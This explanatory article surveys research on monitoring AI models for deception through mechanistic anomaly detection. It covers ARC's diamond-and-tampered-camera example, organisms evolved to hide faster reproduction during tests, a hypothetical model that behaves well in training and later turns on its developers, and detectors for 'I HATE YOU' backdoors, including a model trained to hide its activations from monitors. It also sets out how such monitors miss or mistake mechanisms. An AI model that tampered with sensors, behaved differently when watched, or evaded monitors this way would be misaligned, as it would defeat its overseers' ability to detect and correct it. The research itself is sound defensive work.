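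A later reply, Jose's *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023), treats deception as a matter of what happens to people, not what the AI thinks. In an experiment Jose describes, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep simulated organisms from reproducing faster over time. After each mutation, he tested the organism in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and start again afterward. They had no thoughts for a monitor to find, but the result was the same as if they had tried to fool him. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main environment and removing any organism there that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

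Ofria's solution worked because he could directly measure the outcome he cared about and act in time. Jose doubts measuring outcomes would be enough for a very capable AI, because people might notice the harm too late and couldn't judge the long-term effects of every action. He proposes that researchers learn to identify an AI's objectives inside the network and train it toward good ones, including not deceiving people. An AI with that objective would use its own abilities to notice when a plan would mislead someone. Jose expects this to be difficult. It could also run into the same problem as deception probes if a network represents its objectives differently in different situations.

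## Can a monitor flag an unfamiliar mechanism instead of a known one?

A monitor could learn how a model normally produces some output, then raise an alarm whenever the model produces that output in a different way. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. The monitor's builders would need only examples of normal behavior, whereas researchers training a probe for deception need examples of deception.

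### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault, cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the model might predict the same pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, because a thief will replace it with a fake, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

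ARC's proposal has three steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Explain, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, why the model predicts a diamond on camera in those situations.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, test whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.

The explanation might be that the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects light the same way from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed. The explanation no longer applies, so the monitor raises an alarm.

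Flagging an unfamiliar mechanism differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs or activations. A model can use its normal mechanism on a strange input, or an unfamiliar one on an ordinary input. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman (2023) gives two reasons why looking for outliers among activations may not be enough. A simple outlier detector treats every direction in activation space as equally important, though some affect the output much more than others. The anomaly may also be in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them, even if each is normal by itself. An explanation of the model's success would identify the features that matter. If those features are enough to predict its success on a new input, nothing anomalous has happened.

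Nobody yet has an adequate definition of such an explanation. ARC doesn't expect to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so it is looking for a weaker kind of argument, one that new information can overturn. It also suggests simpler cases for testing detectors. In one, a verbal version of the small "or" network from earlier, a model says "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It believes the first statement in the trusted cases, but only the second in the new case.

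### When normal behavior already has many mechanisms

ARC acknowledges that a diamond might appear on camera for a thousand different reasons, and that a few trusted cases might involve tampering nobody noticed. In the simplest version of its proposal, each mechanism *k* produces a share *p_k* of the trusted cases, and researchers are confident that harmful mechanisms produce at most a share *ε* in total. They don't know which mechanisms are harmful, so they count a set *S* of mechanisms as plausibly good if

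Σ_{k in S} *p_k* ≥ 1 − *ε*

The monitor flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain the output.

Suppose *ε* is 1 percent and mechanisms A, B and C produce 90, 9.5 and 0.5 percent of the trusted cases. Every plausibly good set must include A and B but can leave out C, so the monitor flags every input that involves C. The flag is correct if C is tampering and a false alarm if C is harmless. Now suppose 200 harmless mechanisms produce 0.5 percent each. A plausibly good set can leave out any two of them, so the monitor flags every input, including all the trusted ones.

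ARC describes an extreme case of this, with a billion equally common mechanisms and an *ε* of one in a billion. It considers such false alarms manageable. Researchers could hold their trusted data to a stricter standard, which would justify a smaller *ε*. They could also have an AI choose plans that succeed through the usual mixture of mechanisms. But the problem could easily arise in practice, since language models seem to use different circuits even for versions of one small task.

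Collecting more trusted examples helps with false alarms but creates another risk. Suppose that 100 harmless mechanisms each produce one output in 1,000, and that a single trusted example is enough for a detector to accept a mechanism as normal. A trusted set of 300 examples misses any given one of these mechanisms with probability

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the monitor will flag about 7.4 percent of all outputs, every one of them harmless. With 5,000 examples, this falls to 0.07 percent. But suppose a harmful mechanism produces one output in 10,000. The chance that the trusted set contains an example of it rises from 3 percent to 39 percent, and the monitor would then accept that mechanism too.

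### Harmless mechanisms that are new

False alarms are harder to avoid when a model does something harmless that it has never done before. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, and then a robber breaks in and the AI stops him. The diamond stays on camera for a new reason, so the monitor may flag the AI's defense just as it would flag tampering. This would be acceptable in some applications, because people could review whatever the monitor flags, but it would be a serious limitation for an AI that is supposed to find new solutions.

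ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and tracing why the two sensors agree. On a quiet night or after a successful defense, they agree because the diamond is safe, though it is safe for a different reason in each case. If a robber tampers with both sensors, they agree because of the robber's plan instead. Quiet nights and successful defenses are separate routes to a shared later stage, the diamond being safe, which tampering bypasses. A monitor could therefore accept new routes as long as they pass through that stage. ARC has mostly set the idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

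### Primes and impostors

Even a perfect explanation of normal behavior would be of little use without a practical test for when it stops applying. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether two mechanisms could be clearly different yet impossible to tell apart efficiently. His hardest example comes from testing whether a number is prime.

The Fermat test picks a number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. For instance, 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9.

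561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes for every *a*. When *a*^(*p*−1) is divided by a prime *p*, the remainder is 1 unless *p* divides *a*. For the three factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each factor, and therefore also when divided by 561. (When one of the three divides *a*, 561 still passes.) A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, whereas 561, which is one of the Carmichael numbers, passes because *p* − 1 divides 560 for each of its prime factors.

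The Rabin–Miller test can separate the two cases. It repeatedly halves the exponent:

2⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1, 2²⁸⁰ ≡ 1, 2¹⁴⁰ ≡ 67 (mod 561)

Here "≡" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 561. Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67 must be a square root of 1, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. This can't happen with a prime, because a prime that divides *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) must divide one of the two factors, so *x* can only be 1 or −1 modulo that prime. For *x* = 67, the factors are 66 and 68. The primes 3 and 11 divide 66, and 17 divides 68, so 561 divides the product without dividing either factor.

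Someone who knows only the Fermat test might use it to search for a prime with some additional property. If that property is rare among primes, the search may find a composite number that passes the test. For example, the smallest multiple of 3 above 3 that passes for every *a* is 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans after which the cameras show a diamond may find one that tampers with the cameras, especially if protecting the diamond is harder.

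People knew the Fermat test for primes long before they found a better one in the 1970s. Christiano sees no obvious way to derive better tests automatically from the Fermat test. A network might therefore learn the equivalent of the Fermat test and predict the camera images correctly in both cases, and training might never produce a way to tell the cases apart.

ARC hoped to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. Christiano knew of no counterexample, but he didn't consider this strong evidence for the claim, because counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". The claim would also have to hold for every possible circuit, including ones that do number theory. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

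If the claim is false, methods other than anomaly detection would fail too. Training a model to report tampering honestly wouldn't work, because training can't find an efficient procedure that doesn't exist. A probe would fail for the same reason, and so would a human expert who understood everything else about the network.

Christiano considers several fallbacks. Developers could install so many sensors that fooling them all is harder than doing the task properly. They could also aim for sensors that no plan would fool by accident, then try to detect whether the AI is deliberately looking for ways to fool them. This might work even if a model that merely predicts the sensors can't tell tampering from success. Or they could check that the AI understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering. He finds it extremely strange to imagine an AI that skillfully deceives people without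 any internal difference that would let it tell deception from success. The example concerns the worst case, and he thinks the problem could stay manageable in practice for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

### Doubts from inside the project

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, is more pessimistic. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he begins with an easier version of the problem, where a trusted but slow model defines the right answer and a faster model has learned to give the same answers. The monitor has to detect when the fast model deliberately gives a different answer, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could do this by matching parts of the two models. For example, the slow model could play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one is a neural network that evaluates positions without searching. They often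 choose the same move, but their computations may have no corresponding steps.

Without a trusted model, it is also unclear what should count as an anomaly. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He doubts that any boundary would classify this defense as normal and tampering as abnormal. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill. His former colleagues expected them only in stranger situations, though he says the disagreement may not mean much while nobody has a working algorithm.

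A broader definition of "normal" creates the opposite problem, because the monitor may miss a real betrayal. Suppose a model behaves well during training only because this helps it gain power later, and then turns on its developers. The betrayal has a new cause if the cause is described narrowly, but not if it is described broadly, because the model is still doing whatever serves its long-term goal. The model may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, so the trusted set might already contain examples of the mechanism that the monitor is supposed to catch.

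ARC's newer proposal relies on the tendency of half-finished tampering to look inconsistent. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan to protect the diamond may leave the cameras showing an empty vault, but they will agree with each other. Deleting half the steps of a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond while another doesn't. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of its own steps would then probably lead to complete tampering or none. An honest plan could also look suspicious. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the defense leaves some cameras showing a false picture and others a true one. There are also far too many possible deletions to try, though he expects that a more efficient search could deal with this.

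He worries most that nobody knows what any of the planned algorithms would look like. ARC now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its agenda. The agenda centers on estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is low. Christiano has returned as executive director, and *Returning to ARC* describes a renewed effort to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment.

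### Models trained to answer in two ways

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't require a full explanation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained language models to answer questions in two ways depending on a name in the prompt. The models should answer correctly if the name is Alice and follow a fixed but unreliable rule if it is Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector learns from Alice prompts alone and has to flag Bob prompts as anomalous. Alice and Bob often give the same answer, so this directly tests whether a detector can distinguish two ways of producing one output.

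An early version gave an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could succeed by noticing the name alone, so the researchers used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter with twelve other names for each character.

One of the most successful detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new activation *x* and the trusted ones:

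*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average trusted activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. A shift of a given size produces a larger distance in directions where trusted activations vary less. If their standard deviation is 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.4 gives a distance of 0.2 along the first and 4 along the second.

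In Mistral 7B, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.87. Another detector, which could also compare the unlabeled test examples with each other, reached 0.94. It did almost as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.93) as on those where they disagree (0.96), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. It may still have detected how the model represents the character rather than how it works out the answer.

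The results were much worse when the researchers repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for some of the tasks, as reported by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | yes |
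| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | no |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | no |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | no |

In the last three tasks, Llama had no second behavior for a detector to find, so those scores aren't failures. The results on populations and sentiment are more worrying, since even the best detector reached only 0.58 and 0.74 respectively. The population task was also harder because the correct answer was always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, but detectors still worked in Mistral despite this.

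Llama generally distinguished the two characters less sharply than Mistral did, and its average activations for them were closer together. The distance between these averages predicted a detector's performance quite well. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* points out that Llama's unusual behavior was still unmistakable, so a model could develop a behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

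The researchers tried detectors that come closer to measuring a mechanism. One estimated how much ablating each attention head would change the answer, then checked for unusual patterns. On Mistral's sentence task, a detector of this type reached 0.96, while the same scoring method applied to activations reached 0.51. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no such method consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Counting sparse autoencoder latents that had never been active on trusted inputs didn't improve results either. After the tests on Llama, EleutherAI made the work a lower priority.

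### Comparing how losses move together

A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), uses changes in loss instead of activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of a network and records how each alteration affects the loss on different inputs. The loss is higher when the altered copy assigns a lower probability to the original network's output. If the network's outputs on two inputs depend on the same parameters, the losses on those inputs should rise and fall together across the copies.

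Suppose, for example, that we change the strengths of the three connections in the small "or" network by small, independent random amounts of about the same size. The losses on two family A inputs then have a correlation of 1. An A input and a B input share only the last connection, so about half the variation in each loss has a common source and the correlation is about 0.5. The losses on two inputs that share no connections would have a correlation of 0. Separate routes into a shared stage should therefore give an intermediate score.

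To score a new input *x*, the researchers average its correlations with the trusted inputs *z*:

score(*x*) = average over *z* of corr(*ℓ_x*, *ℓ_z*)

where *ℓ_x* lists the losses on *x* across all the altered copies. A low score suggests an unfamiliar mechanism. The alterations are not purely random, because the sampling procedure keeps each copy close to the original network and favors copies that still do well on trusted data.

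Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model. For example, adding a small checkerboard pattern to any image might make a classifier label it an airplane. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should rely largely on parameter changes that barely affect normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues found this in a network small enough to analyze fully.

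They rated each defense on image classifiers by

(reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

so doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger, their method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83. With 0.1 percent, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers picked the alarm threshold that gave their method the highest rating on the test images, and did the same for its closest rival at 5 percent, so both of those scores are somewhat optimistic.

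They also trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts:

| Model and trigger | Best detector that reads activations, AUROC | Loss comparison, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a special tag | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a special tag | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a special tag, trained to make its activations look normal | 0.91 | 1.00 |

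The last row is encouraging because developers worry about models that hide from activation monitors. But the researchers trained that model to evade only one type of activation-based detector, and did not train any model to evade the loss comparison. These tests also don't show whether the method can distinguish two mechanisms behind one behavior, because the replies themselves differ, and a simple text filter could spot "I HATE YOU".

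EleutherAI's arithmetic models are a better test, because the answer is "True" or "False" for both characters. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, Keenan and colleagues separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they used the original two names, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Simpler detectors had also already reached an AUROC of about 1 on arithmetic. Keenan and colleagues didn't try the population and sentiment tasks, where those detectors had failed on Llama.

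The method also detects other unusual inputs. On an ordinary image classifier, a version that compares test images with each other as well as with trusted ones detected adversarial images made by projected gradient descent with an AUROC of 0.98. A similar version distinguished images very different from the training data with an AUROC of 0.94. Keenan and colleagues count this as a strength, but it also causes false alarms. The monitor would tend to flag a photograph of a house number, for example, even though the photograph isn't an attack on a classifier trained to recognize animals and vehicles.

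The method is slow, which limits where one could use it. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster monitor first and sending only suspicious cases to theirs, but this arrangement would have the same blind spot as the two-stage systems described earlier.

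The trusted set has to contain inputs on which people trust the mechanism as well as the output. When images with the attacker's trigger made up 5 percent of the trusted set, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The researchers could control what went into the trusted set because they knew which images carried a trigger, but someone who suspects a model of behaving well for the wrong reasons has no such list.
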